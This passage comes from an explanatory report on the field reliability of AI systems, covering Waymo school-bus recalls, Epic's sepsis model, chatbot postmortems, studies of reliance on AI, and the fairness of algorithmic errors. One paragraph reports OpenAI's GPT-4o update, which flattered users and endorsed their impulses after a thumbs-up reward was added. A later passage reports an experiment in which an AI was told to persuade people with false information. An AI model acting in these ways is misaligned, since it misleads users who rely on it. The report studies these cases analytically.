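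Waymo sent a software correction for illegal school bus passing to all 3,067 affected cars between November 5 and 17. It had counted 12 traffic citations by then and knew of no collisions. But Tanya Topka (2025), in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, an email from NHTSA to the company, mentions 19 incidents that the Austin school district alone had documented by November 24. The district had asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road when children were travelling to and from school, and Topka asked whether it had done so. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo refused because it believed its software changes were sufficient. Waymo filed a formal recall on December 10.

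The violations continued, and the Austin school district had counted 24 by mid-January, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*.

One of the new incidents, in Austin on January 12, had a different cause. According to the National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), an empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was picking up pupils. Its software then prompted a remote worker in Michigan to say whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms.

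The software made the right first move and a person made the mistake, but this still counts as a failure of the system because Waymo designed the remote service as part of how its cars handle difficult situations. The service failed at a task that the car's own equipment had nearly completed, and the danger to the children at the bus stop was the same whether software or a person was at fault. Five human drivers passed the same bus during the same stop, and Waymo's safety board reviewed how often people pass school buses illegally before deciding on the recall. That comparison is relevant to how much danger the cars add, but a car that ignores stop signals isn't performing as required, even if many people break the same law.

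In November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to find out whether the correction had worked. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo said the correction was complete.

The fact that most of the incidents came after the correction does not quite prove that it failed, because the faulty software was in wide use for only about two months beforehand, while the period afterwards could be several times as long. Suppose there were 10 incidents in the first 9 school weeks and 15 in the next 38. Then 60 percent would have come after the correction, although the weekly rate had fallen by nearly two thirds. The actual numbers are unavailable because NHTSA's public filing marks the totals as confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most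 Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). Even if the rate did fall, the correction did not end the failures.

Waymo told reporters that it had received no citations since March. This is encouraging, but schools close for much of the summer, and a citation requires a camera or a police officer to record the violation.

### How a good average hid the failure

None of these incidents caused a crash, so Waymo's crash rates do not include them. Counting each one as a failure would hardly have changed the average. Twelve citations in the seven weeks from late September, at two million miles a week, come to less than one per million miles.

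This failure should be measured per encounter with a stopped school bus, not per mile, because parents need to know how often a car that meets a stopped bus drives past it. If Waymo's cars had met 1,000 stopped buses in Austin by mid-January, 24 violations would be a failure rate of 2.4 percent. If they had met 100,000, the rate would be 0.024 percent. Without the number of encounters, nobody outside the company can tell whether the failure is rare or common.

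The cars also share their software, so a faulty update can cause every car in the fleet to make the same mistake on the same morning. Human drivers are less likely to fail together, since the drivers behind someone who passes a school bus may still stop. Waymo's large mileage is therefore good evidence about the many kinds of situation its cars meet constantly, but much weaker evidence about an uncommon situation after a recent update, even if that situation is predictable.

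Besides the school bus case, Waymo also recalled software in 2026 that could let a car slow down and then drive into standing water on faster roads, according to a letter from NHTSA. Another NHTSA letter concerns software that could let cars enter closed freeway construction zones and continue at speed. City drivers can expect to encounter both floods and roadworks eventually. In both cases Waymo limited where or when its cars could drive while it worked on a permanent fix, in effect narrowing the conditions under which it vouched for them.

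### Epic's sepsis model

A widely used hospital program for predicting sepsis became a standard example of the risk of trusting a vendor's figures. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and delays in treating it cause deaths. Epic Systems, the largest supplier of electronic health records to American hospitals, built a model into its software that repeatedly scores each patient's risk of developing sepsis.

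In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, Andrew Wong and colleagues (2021) tested Epic's model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of them. Epic had reported an area under the curve (the chance that the model ranks a patient with sepsis above one without it) of 0.76 to 0.83, but in Michigan it was 0.63.

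The researchers then applied an alert threshold within the range Epic recommended. The model flagged 18 percent of all stays but missed 67 percent of the patients who had sepsis. Only 12 percent of the flagged patients had sepsis, so staff would have had to assess about eight people to find one case. Doctors had already begun treating some of those cases. The alerts identified just 183 patients with sepsis whom doctors had not given antibiotics in time.

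Epic objected that the study did not account for the tuning hospitals are supposed to do before they switch the model on. Tuning the threshold can trade missed cases for false alarms, but it can't change the area under the curve, which summarises performance across all thresholds.

Part of the gap probably came from which scores were counted as predictions. Epic's model used information such as whether a doctor had ordered antibiotics, and a doctor usually orders them for sepsis only after suspecting it. Fahad Kamran and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured this effect in about 77,000 hospital stays. When they included scores from the whole stay, the model ranked a patient with sepsis above one without it 87 percent of the time. The figure fell to 62 percent when they used only scores from before the patient met the clinical criteria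 for sepsis, and to 53 percent when they used only scores from before a doctor had ordered a blood culture, an early sign of suspicion. The model was least accurate before doctors suspected sepsis, when a warning would have been most useful, because it didn't yet have the information their orders provide.

A model that predicts poorly can still be useful. Yasir Tarabichi and colleagues (2022) ran a randomised trial in a Cleveland hospital's emergency department, where staff saw the model's alerts for only some patients. Among 598 patients, the typical wait for antibiotics was 2.3 hours with the alerts and 3.0 hours without. The alerts went to pharmacists as well as doctors, so the trial tested the way care was organised as much as it tested the model. Its findings are compatible with the Michigan results because it measured what staff did after an alert, while Wong's team measured how often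 the alerts were right.

The model's performance also depended on the hospital. Patrick Lyons and colleagues (2023) compared nine hospitals in a single network and found that the model generally did worse at those where more patients had sepsis or cancer, which are the hospitals that most need a warning system.

In 2022 Epic revised the model. The health news site STAT reported that the new version relied less on antibiotic orders and used a more widely accepted definition of when sepsis begins, and that Epic now advised hospitals to train the model on their own patients before using it. These changes respond to the criticisms, but local training makes the product harder to evaluate. If every hospital trains its own copy, a good result in Michigan is evidence about the Michigan copy, and hospitals elsewhere have to test theirs.

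### Medical AI that changes with its patients

A model's performance can also decline in a hospital where it once worked because the patients change, which is a common form of drift. Early in 2020, American hospitals cancelled routine operations and began to fill with Covid patients. Karandeep Singh's group at Michigan, which had also worked on the 2021 evaluation, counted the alerts from Epic's model at 24 hospitals during those weeks. The number of patients fell by 35 percent, but the number of daily alerts rose by 43 percent, so the share of patients with an alert more than doubled. Some of the increase was surely correct, since the remaining patients were sicker. But staff had more alerts to answer as Covid patients arrived, and the University of Michigan's hospital switched its alerts off that April.

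When the requests a shop receives change, it can at least check later whether each refund followed the policy, but a hospital often can't tell as easily whether a warning was right.

When staff prevent the outcome a model predicts, the records make its alerts look less accurate than they were. Suppose a sepsis model raises alerts for 100 patients, 30 of whom would develop sepsis if nobody acted. Staff respond to every alert, and prompt treatment prevents 20 of the 30 cases. The records then show sepsis in only 10 of the 100 patients, so the alerts appear to be right 10 percent of the time instead of 30. A more effective response would lower that figure further. A model retrained on these records would learn that the 20 patients whose sepsis was prevented were never at risk.

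Hospitals can instead monitor a model's inputs, which doesn't require waiting for outcomes. Vallijah Subasri and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts for the Responsible Deployment of Clinical AI Models*, tried this with a model that predicts deaths among hospital patients, using records from seven hospitals in Toronto. Their software compared incoming patients with those in the training data and raised an alarm when the two groups differed too much. It detected changes from several causes, including the pandemic and moving a model from one type of hospital to another. Retraining the model after such alarms improved its predictions during the pandemic. But not every change in the patients harms a model, so the software has to identify the harmful ones, and eventually someone has to check the model's predictions against real outcomes.

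Recall records give a rough picture of how reliable AI medical devices are in use. In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Branden Lee and colleagues (2025) examined 950 devices that the US Food and Drug Administration had authorised. Sixty of them accounted for 182 recalls, most often for errors in diagnosis or measurement, and about 43 percent of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. These early recalls suggest that testing before sale missed faults that soon appeared in ordinary use.

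The 890 devices that were not recalled may be no more reliable than those that were. A recall happens only after someone notices a fault, and a model can slowly become less accurate without an obvious breakdown. In September 2025 the Food and Drug Administration asked manufacturers, hospitals and the public how they measure the performance of AI devices in practice and how they detect drift. The request suggests that the agency did not already have dependable figures.

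### Chatbots from one day to the next

No chatbot company publishes anything comparable to Waymo's data on miles and crashes, so outsiders have to create their own record by asking chatbots questions. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, put the same questions to several leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. For the project's first report, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, its staff marked repeated answers to 22 questions by hand. The questions ranged from simple facts to disputed subjects such as voter identification and support for asylum seekers.

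Each answer was judged on factual accuracy, openness about sources and doubts, whether the information was current, consistency, and balance on matters important to democracy. Consistency meant that a chatbot gives materially the same answer on different days and when the question is reworded.

Full Fact found that the chatbots answered many questions accurately, and none repeated the main falsehoods associated with the more sensitive topics. They were clearly inconsistent in only a handful of cases, including one in which the chatbot stopped giving a coherent answer. Other weaknesses were more common. Chatbots presented old policies and figures as current, and several described a rule from one part of the United Kingdom as if it applied in all four nations.

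Asking a question once a day also can't show why an answer changed. The company may have updated the model, a web search may have returned different pages, or the software may have drawn different tokens. If a chatbot has a constant 90 percent chance of answering a question correctly, one of its answers on two successive days will be right and the other wrong 18 percent of the time. Asking each question several times a day would help to separate this chance variation from a real change. The distinction would not matter much to a person who asked only once and got the wrong answer, but the company could use it to decide whether to look for a fault.

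The 22 questions also aren't a representative sample of what people ask, so they can't be used to estimate how often AI systems fail in everyday use. Their advantage is that Full Fact chose them independently of the companies, on subjects where a wrong answer could affect someone's vote or income.

### Faults that providers found late

Companies sometimes explain why their systems got worse. In September 2025, after weeks of user complaints that its Claude models' answers had deteriorated, Anthropic published *A postmortem of three recent issues*. The company traced the problem to three overlapping faults in the software and servers that run the models.

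The first sent some requests to servers set up for a version of the model that could handle much longer texts. It began on August 5 and at first affected about 0.8 percent of requests to one model, Claude Sonnet 4. A routine change to how traffic was shared among servers then made it much worse, and in the worst hour, on August 31, it affected 16 percent. The misrouting tended to persist, so a user whose first request went to the wrong server was likely to be sent there again. Some customers therefore had repeated problems while others saw nothing wrong. About 30 percent of people who used the company's coding tool in that period had at least one message misrouted.

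The second fault made some servers give a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear. A user who asked a question in English might get Thai or Chinese characters in the reply. The third fault came from a hidden error in the software that prepares code for Google's specialised chips. When the system picked out the most likely tokens before the draw, this error sometimes made it lose the single most likely one. The error depended on details such as the batch size, so the same request could work at one moment and fail at another.

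Anthropic's routine tests did not detect the decline. The company said this was partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, which can leave a benchmark score almost unchanged. Its privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations users complained about. The three faults produced different symptoms on different servers, so the complaints seemed to contradict one another. Anthropic said it would run more sensitive tests, and run them continuously on the servers customers use.

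Other failures come from a deliberate change that works as designed. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and the new version excessively flattered users and endorsed their doubts and impulses. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, the company explained that it had added a reward based on whether users gave replies a thumbs up, which may have weakened the influence that kept sycophancy in check. The update did well in OpenAI's usual tests and in a trial with a small share of users. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test specifically for sycophancy and went ahead.

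Such accounts are more informative about causes than any outside measurement, since only the company can inspect its servers and training. They are weaker evidence of how much harm a fault did. Anthropic counted misrouted requests rather than bad answers, and many of those requests may have received good answers. Companies also write these accounts after users have noticed a problem, so a fault that makes a model slightly worse at Portuguese contract law could last for months without producing enough complaints to start an investigation.

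### What field records add and what they miss

Field records include conditions nobody thought to test, which is their clearest advantage. Waymo could have tested its cars with school buses thousands of times without including a remote worker who gives the wrong answer. Field records also cover the people around a system, such as the pharmacists who acted on sepsis alerts, and they are the only evidence about outcomes too rare to appear in a test of any practical size.

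The main weakness of these records is that somebody has to notice a failure and report it. The insurance institute estimates that about half of all car crashes go unreported, and the same is likely true of less dramatic errors. If one customer in ten who loses a valid claim complains to the shop, five complaints a month mean about 50 wrongful refusals. Customers who receive money the policy doesn't allow will hardly ever complain, so the complaints file makes the agent look both harsher and more reliable than it is.

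A change in reporting rules can look like a change in a system's reliability. Until 2025, American driverless-car companies had to report minor incidents such as a car scraping its underside while entering a car park. The government then brought the reporting threshold closer to the one for human drivers. Comparing raw totals from before and after would show an improvement even if the cars drove no better.

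Disclosure is also partly voluntary. Companies must report their crashes to NHTSA but not their mileage, and only Waymo, among the companies in the institute's study, provided driverless mileage. Cruise, which has since closed its taxi service, had 50 crashes serious enough to report to the police, but the researchers couldn't calculate a rate without its mileage. A company with a good record has more reason to publish it, so the public figures probably make the industry as a whole look safer than it is. The institute also warns that current data collection isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion of driverless cars.

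The shop has an easier task because it owns all its records. Each month, its staff could check a random sample of the agent's decisions, including those that drew no complaint, and note which version of the model made each one. They could then estimate the agent's error rate and see whether the errors began with an update.

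## Studies of what people expect and how they rely on AI

If the shop's agent decides 97 percent of claims correctly, the harm from the other 3 percent depends partly on how customers respond. A customer who assumes the agent is right will accept a wrongful refusal, while one who doubts it may appeal. Researchers have studied what people expect of AI and what they do with its answers, and the two don't always match.

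### How many people worry about unreliability

Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, published in March 2026, is based on interviews with more than 80,000 people in 159 countries. For one week in December 2025, the company invited everyone with an account on its Claude chatbot to be interviewed by Claude. Claude asked what they hoped AI would do for them, and then how AI might develop in ways that went against those hopes. Claude also sorted the answers into categories, and one person could raise several concerns.

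Unreliability was the most common concern, at 26.7 percent, ahead of jobs and the economy (22.3 percent) and the loss of human autonomy (21.9 percent). The category covers invented facts, inaccuracy, false citations and the burden of checking, so it doesn't separate an AI that is often wrong from one that is inconsistent. The figure also depends on how the interviews were sorted. When Claude searched whole interviews for complaints that unreliability gets in the way of good decisions, it found them in 37 percent, and about four in five of those people spoke from experience. Nearly half of the lawyers had run into unreliability themselves, yet lawyers were the most likely to say that AI had improved their decisions.

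All the participants were Claude users who chose to be interviewed. People who gave up on AI because of its mistakes were probably not among them, which would make the concern look rarer than it is. But regular users have also seen more mistakes, which would make it look more common. The participants were also talking to a product of the company asking the questions. The 26.7 percent figure is therefore good evidence that many committed users worry about unreliability, but it is not an estimate for the general public. Unreliability was the most common worry, but concern about jobs was the best predictor of a person's overall view of AI.

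An academic survey, *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), asked users how false answers had affected their trust in language models. Trust had not changed for 49 percent, had fallen slightly for 20 percent, and had fallen a lot for 31 percent. Some people in the last group had not known that models make things up, and probably lost trust during the survey, when they saw an example.

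*When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,000 American AI users and found that most say they check what AI tells them at least sometimes, mostly by searching elsewhere or looking at the sources. Several of the researchers were at Meta, which has its own chatbot. People are less careful in experiments. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) gave 308 people AI answers to difficult factual questions, some with links to sources, and 189 of them never opened a link. Opening one was easy, but the participants had less reason to check than someone with a real problem.

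### Relying too much and too little

Researchers who study how people use machines treat trust as an attitude and reliance as a choice, a distinction that *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) traces to earlier work on human factors. They leave aside the moral expectations that philosophers attach to trust. Their aim is appropriate reliance, which means accepting correct advice and rejecting incorrect advice. Over-reliance is accepting incorrect advice, and under-reliance is rejecting correct advice.

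People should not aim to follow a system only as often as it is right. Suppose a member of the shop's staff reviews the agent's recommendations, which are right 90 percent of the time. If she follows a random 90 percent of them and reverses the rest, she will be right on only 82 percent of claims (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), compared with 90 percent if she follows them all. To beat 90 percent, she needs some way to tell which recommendations are doubtful.

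General trust in an AI system doesn't help people judge when to rely on it. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), people who trusted a chatbot more were more likely to reach the right answer when the chatbot was right, and less likely when it was wrong. Srinivasan (2025) tested an assistant that gave reasons for its advice when the user's trust was low and reasons against it when trust was high. This reduced inappropriate reliance by up to 38 percent in tests with laypeople answering science questions and doctors making diagnoses.

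### Older findings about automated aids

Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon (2007) combined the results of 20 studies of automated aids that diagnose problems or warn of them. They estimated that people did worse with an aid than without one when the aid's reliability was below about 70 percent.

People often rely on a bad aid even though they could avoid this loss by ignoring it. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* puts the threshold for a useful aid at around 75 percent reliability, and notes that people may keep depending on an aid below that level even when they would do better alone. When the aid is better than they are, they tend to gain less from it than they would by following it every time. The threshold can't be the same for everyone, since an aid that is right 80 percent of the time might help a novice and hinder an expert.

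Poor AI advice does more harm when people don't know how poor it is. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2024), participants read transcripts from a game show and judged who was lying. Those with a poor AI adviser did worse than they would have on their own, but recovered once the researchers told them how accurate the adviser was.

Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey (2015) found that people sometimes rely too little on algorithms. Participants in their forecasting experiments could stake their earnings on an algorithm's predictions or on a person's. Those who had watched the algorithm make mistakes were less likely to choose it, even if they had also seen it predict more accurately than the person. The researchers called this algorithm aversion. In other studies, people preferred algorithms to human judgment, so aversion is not a general rule.

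### When people see AI make mistakes

Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, asked the same question about a tool that draws diagrams from written instructions. They showed 577 American adults ten attempts, of which one, three or five failed. Each participant then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success.

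| Failures seen in ten attempts | Average bid | Expected reward at that failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 cents | 45 cents |
| 3 | 24 cents | 35 cents |
| 5 | 21 cents | 25 cents |

The last column is a simple calculation that assumes the tool would keep succeeding at the rate participants had seen. Errors lowered bids much less than they lowered the tool's value, and participants undervalued the best version most. They may have bid low partly out of caution, or because they doubted their own ability to write the instructions. Failures on simple diagrams did not reduce bids significantly more than failures on complicated ones, which is surprising because a tool that fails at easy tasks might seem harder to predict.

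Outside a laboratory, people often don't find out whether an answer was right. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this matters. In one of its four experiments, 420 psychology students answered 30 questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then got advice on five of them from an AI assistant. On the first four, the assistant argued either for the right answer every time or for the wrong one every time. On the fifth, it always argued against a correct answer that the student was very sure of (95 percent confident, on average). Some students had a conversation with the assistant and others saw only its answer. The table gives the share who switched to the wrong answer.

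| Form of advice | After four right answers | After four wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, student told the correct answer each time | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation, student not told | 38% | 48% |
| Answer only, student told the correct answer each time | 25% | 6% |
| Answer only, student not told | 19% | 16% |

Without feedback, the assistant's record made no significant difference to how often it persuaded people. In an earlier experiment, 128 students discussed questions they were unsure about, and the assistant persuaded them about 90 percent of the time whether it had been right in all, half or none of the previous conversations. Reliance started high and fell only when people saw evidence of mistakes. Even with feedback, in an experiment with 123 students, an assistant that had been wrong four times in a row still persuaded 61 percent of them on a question they were unsure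 about.

The 67 percent in the first row is over-reliance, but those students had reason to trust the assistant. They had seen from the feedback that it answered all four questions correctly, while they had been confidently wrong on two of them. The assistant then changed without warning, as a rented model might after a bad update. A good record can therefore leave people more vulnerable when a system gets worse.

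In the fourth experiment, people followed AI advisers 83 percent of the time and human advisers 65 percent, the reverse of algorithm aversion. The human advisers were other participants, not experts, so the result doesn't show that people would prefer a chatbot to a human expert. The AI was also told to persuade people, using false information if necessary, and an ordinary assistant would probably be less forceful.

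### Inconsistency as a warning

Without feedback, people can still notice a mistake when an AI's explanation contradicts itself. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, one wrong answer stated that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave population figures that put the share at about half. Participants agreed with wrong answers 69.7 percent of the time when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83.3 percent when it was consistent. Only three of the 12 wrong explanations contained a contradiction, and the researchers had not planned them, so the questions may have differed in other ways too.

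Other features of the answers also changed how often people agreed with them.

| What the answer included | Agreement when the AI was right | Agreement when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Links to sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Explanations made people more likely to agree with an answer, whether it was right or wrong. Links without explanations made people more likely to agree with right answers and less likely to agree with wrong ones. The links led to real and mostly accurate pages, which chatbots don't always provide. In the first row, people agreed with wrong answers more often than right ones because the researchers had chosen questions that people usually get wrong.

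*Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) reports a similar experiment, in which consistency strongly affected reliance but correctness had no significant effect. Participants could see a contradiction, but they rarely knew enough to recognise a wrong answer. Making a model more consistent without making it more accurate therefore removes one of the few signs users have that something is wrong.

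Someone who sees only one run of an AI system can't see whether its answers vary between runs. A company could show people several runs instead. *One vs. Many* (2024) tested this with 252 people, who read one or more AI-written passages answering the same question. When the passages disagreed, people thought the AI was less capable but understood the information better.

### Stated confidence

A system can also warn people by expressing doubt. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people to judge from a model's explanation how likely its answer was to be right. People overestimated the models' accuracy, and longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers changed the wording of the explanations to match the probability the model had calculated for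 its answer, people's estimates improved, and they got better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

How certain a model sounds may not match how accurate it is. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou, 2025) found that about 15 percent of the answers GPT-4o expressed with strong certainty were wrong, ranging from 11 percent in English to 18 percent in Mandarin. The study also found that bilingual participants were more willing to rely on a hedged answer in Japanese, where hedging is common, than on its English translation.

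When an AI system expresses as much doubt about good answers as about bad ones, the only effect is that people rely less on all of them. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes earlier research in which hedging made people accept fewer answers without making their decisions more accurate. It also cites evidence that people are influenced more by the accuracy they observe than by the confidence a system states.

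In an experiment with 5,151 people, Warren and colleagues added confidence labels, percentages or sources to chatbot answers about gardening, maths and medicine. These additions had a small effect on people's opinions of the chatbot, but the effect disappeared once people learned whether the answer was right. In separate interviews, eight AI users disagreed about what a confidence figure means. Some took it as the chance that the answer was right, others took it as the share of the answer that was accurate, and one thought high confidence meant that the AI had already checked. A shop that displays "85% confident" beside a refusal can't assume that customers will read it as a probability.

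### How safe a driverless car has to be

In *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?*, Peng Liu, Run Yang and Zhigang Xu (2019) asked 499 people whether they would accept various levels of traffic risk. Some judged human-driven vehicles and others self-driving ones. Comparing the two groups, the researchers estimated that self-driving vehicles would have to be four to five times as safe as human-driven ones for people to tolerate them. Half of the respondents wanted the risk from self-driving vehicles to be about 100 times lower than the current traffic risk.

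Waymo reports that its taxis are already about 5.6 times as safe as human drivers on injury crashes, though the survey used a different measure of risk. No one could soon show that driverless cars meet the stricter demand of causing 100 times fewer deaths than American drivers. By the rule of three, showing this would take about 27.5 billion miles without a death, roughly 100 times the distance Waymo's cars had covered by the end of June 2026.

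Azim Shariff, Jean-François Bonnefon and Iyad Rahwan (2021) studied the reasons for such demands in three studies with 4,566 participants. One reason they found was algorithm aversion. Another was that people tend to think they drive better than average, so a car that is safer than the average driver may not seem safer than they are. Most drivers can't be better than the median driver, so part of the demand rests on a mistake.

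Answers to hypothetical questions may also predict behaviour poorly. Someone who asks in a survey for a hundredfold improvement might still take a driverless taxi when it is raining and the fare is low. Ridership figures would show that choice, but not the views of pedestrians and other drivers, who share the risk even though they did not choose the ride.

Surveys and ridership can't establish how much reliability people are entitled to. If customers had learned from years of wrongful refusals to expect the shop to reject one valid refund claim in five, an agent that did so would meet their expectations, but the shop would still owe them the refunds. Wanting a car 100 times safer than a human driver doesn't give anyone a right to one either.

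## Moral arguments about consistency and how much is enough

Suppose two customers return the same model of kettle with the same fault on the same day, and the shop's agent refunds one and refuses the other. The refused customer can complain both that the policy entitled her to a refund and that the shop treated her worse than someone in the same position. Her entitlement alone shows that the shop wronged her, so it is not obvious what the unequal treatment adds.

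### Treating like cases alike

The idea that justice means treating like cases alike is thousands of years old. The legal scholar Westen argued in 1982 that it is empty, because nobody can apply it without another standard that determines which cases are alike, and that standard is enough to decide how to treat them. Under the shop's policy, the fault and the purchase date matter and the customer's name doesn't. Anyone who applies the policy correctly to each customer will treat the two kettle claims alike without thinking about equality.

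Comparing cases can even lead to a bad decision. If the agent wrongly refused a valid claim yesterday, consistency would favour refusing an identical one today, but that would wrong a second customer without helping the first.

*In Defense of Equality*, a reply to Westen, concedes that equality is insufficient by itself but argues that it is necessary, because no other concept shows that treating people differently matters. Greenawalt (1983), in *How Empty Is the Idea of Equality*, also finds moral content that Westen overlooked in the principle. At a minimum, it seems right that when two identical claims get different answers, the shop owes someone an explanation, even before anyone has worked out which answer was correct.

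Marmor (2004), in *Should Like Cases Be Treated Alike?*, finds that the principle of treating like cases alike can matter in its own right when the other relevant reasons don't settle the result. He imagines two matching armed robberies for which any sentence from 8 to 12 years would be proportionate. One court imposes 10 years and another 12. Neither sentence is wrong, but the second robber may still feel unfairly treated. The refund agent would face a similar choice if the shop let it offer a voucher of $10 to $20 as an apology for a late delivery.

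Marmor considers two reasons for following the earlier decision. Uniform decisions reassure people that prejudice did not affect their case, and people may have made plans that depend on past rulings. He finds both fairly weak for sentencing. Published reasons and appeals are probably better protection against prejudice, since a biased judge can nearly always find some difference between two cases. And although people need to predict their taxes in order to plan, nobody needs to help robbers predict their sentences.

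The worry about prejudice is partly justified for the vouchers, because customers can't see how the agent chose the amount. The shop could fix this cheaply by always offering $15. Still, a customer who gets $12 when her neighbour got $15 has a much weaker complaint than one who loses a refund she was owed. The agent's consistency matters morally mostly because it gives customers what the policy promises them.

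### The same error everywhere

Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman (2022) argue in *The Algorithmic Leviathan* that an arbitrary decision by itself usually wrongs nobody. They write about hiring and lending, where decision-makers are largely free to choose their own criteria. A lender who rejects a good borrower for an arbitrary reason loses money, but the lender does not owe it to the borrower to pursue profit efficiently, so the arbitrariness alone does not wrong her.

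Creel and Hellman allow exceptions. Rejecting someone because of her race wrongs her, whether or not the rejection is arbitrary. An employer who announces one set of criteria and uses another may also wrong people who relied on the announcement. The refund agent's case belongs with these exceptions because the shop has told customers when it will pay, so the shop cannot use their argument to excuse refusing the kettle claim.

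Creel and Hellman argue that the moral position changes when many institutions make the same arbitrary error. Suppose the few Williams College graduates in a model's training data all happened to default on their loans. The model might learn to reject everyone who went there. If one lender uses it, Williams graduates can borrow elsewhere, but if every lender does, they can't borrow at all. This can happen even when lenders buy different products, because rival companies often train their models on the same data. Shutting a person out of work or credit altogether requires a justification, and an arbitrary rule has none. Creel and Hellman doubt that even a profitable rule would always be justified.

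The effect of errors depends heavily on whether they repeat. Suppose 100 people, all of whom would repay a loan, apply to the same ten lenders, and each lender wrongly refuses ten applicants.

| Refusals per person | People, if all lenders make the same errors | People, if errors are random and independent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 35 |
| 1 | 0 | 39 |
| 2 | 0 | 19 |
| 3 | 0 | 6 |
| 4 to 9 | 0 | 1 |
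| All 10 | 10 | 0 |

Both columns contain about 100 wrongful refusals, and every lender judges about 90 percent of applicants correctly. With fixed errors, ten people can't borrow anywhere. With random errors, the expected number refused by all ten lenders is 100 × 0.1¹⁰, or one in 100 million, although about 65 people get at least one refusal. Even if only five of each lender's ten errors always fell on the same five people, those five would get no loan. A regulator who tested the lenders one at a time would find them all equally accurate and miss the problem.

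*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) looked for this pattern in 4.2 million job applications that one vendor, pymetrics, had screened for 156 employers. Applicants played online games, and a model for each position used the results to recommend them or not. Of the people who applied for four positions, 10 percent were recommended for none of them. The share would be roughly 3 percent if the decisions were independent and each had the average rejection rate of 41.8 percent. Only 522 people applied for exactly ten positions, and 4 percent of them, about 21 people, were recommended for none, which is also more than chance would produce.

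When pymetrics ran 939 applicants through 495 of its models for the study, even the least successful applicant got recommendations from 52. But few people apply that widely. In a simulation of more realistic job searches, applicants needed 25 applications to bring the chance of being rejected everywhere below 0.1 percent, compared with 10 if the models had been independent.

Shared errors are one explanation for the clustering. The vendor reused an applicant's game results for up to 330 days, so one bad session could count against her for most of a year. But some applicants may have suited these jobs less well, and employers who judged accurately and independently would also have rejected them repeatedly. Bommasani and colleagues point to an earlier experiment in which researchers sent fictional applications to 108 large American companies and found that repeated rejection was no more common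 than independent decisions would produce. However, the researchers had designed the applications to be equally appealing, which weakens the comparison because there was little reason for the same ones to fail everywhere.

### Lotteries for scarce goods

One remedy for repeated errors is to add chance on purpose. Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024) argue for this in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, using the philosopher John Broome's theory of fairness. When several people have a claim to something they can't share, Broome would hold a lottery in which stronger claims get better chances. Suppose two patients need the same kidney, and one has an estimated 51 percent chance of surviving with it and the other 49 percent. Always choosing the patient with the higher estimate gives the other no chance of getting the kidney, because of a difference that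 may be smaller than the error in the estimates.

The philosopher Brad Hooker objected that a weighted lottery will sometimes produce a terrible result. If one patient had a 99 percent chance of survival and another had a 1 percent chance, it would be very unfair for the second to win. Jain and colleagues therefore suggest a partial lottery, which leaves out the clearest cases. For example, a lender with 20 loans and 100 applicants could give loans to the ten strongest applicants and draw lots among the next 20 for the other ten.

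In their simulations, the partial lottery lowered expected success by less than five percentage points. In one setting, the share of people rejected by every institution fell by more than 20 percent, while expected success fell by about two points. They also tested the lottery on Swiss unemployment records, where the aim was to help people who would otherwise stay out of work for at least a year. Choosing the people with the highest predicted risk was right only about 63 percent of the time, and the partial lottery lowered that by less than one point. When predictions are this uncertain, a lottery among people near the cut-off reduces accuracy very little.

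Some research funders, including the British Academy and the Volkswagen Foundation, already draw lots among all proposals above a quality threshold, according to *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (2025). A clearly weaker proposal can therefore beat a stronger one. *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection* (2026) describes a lottery in which each candidate's chance rises steadily with her score, without sudden jumps, so that similar candidates have similar chances. This fits the principle of treating like cases alike if "treatment" means the chance a person gets and not the result.

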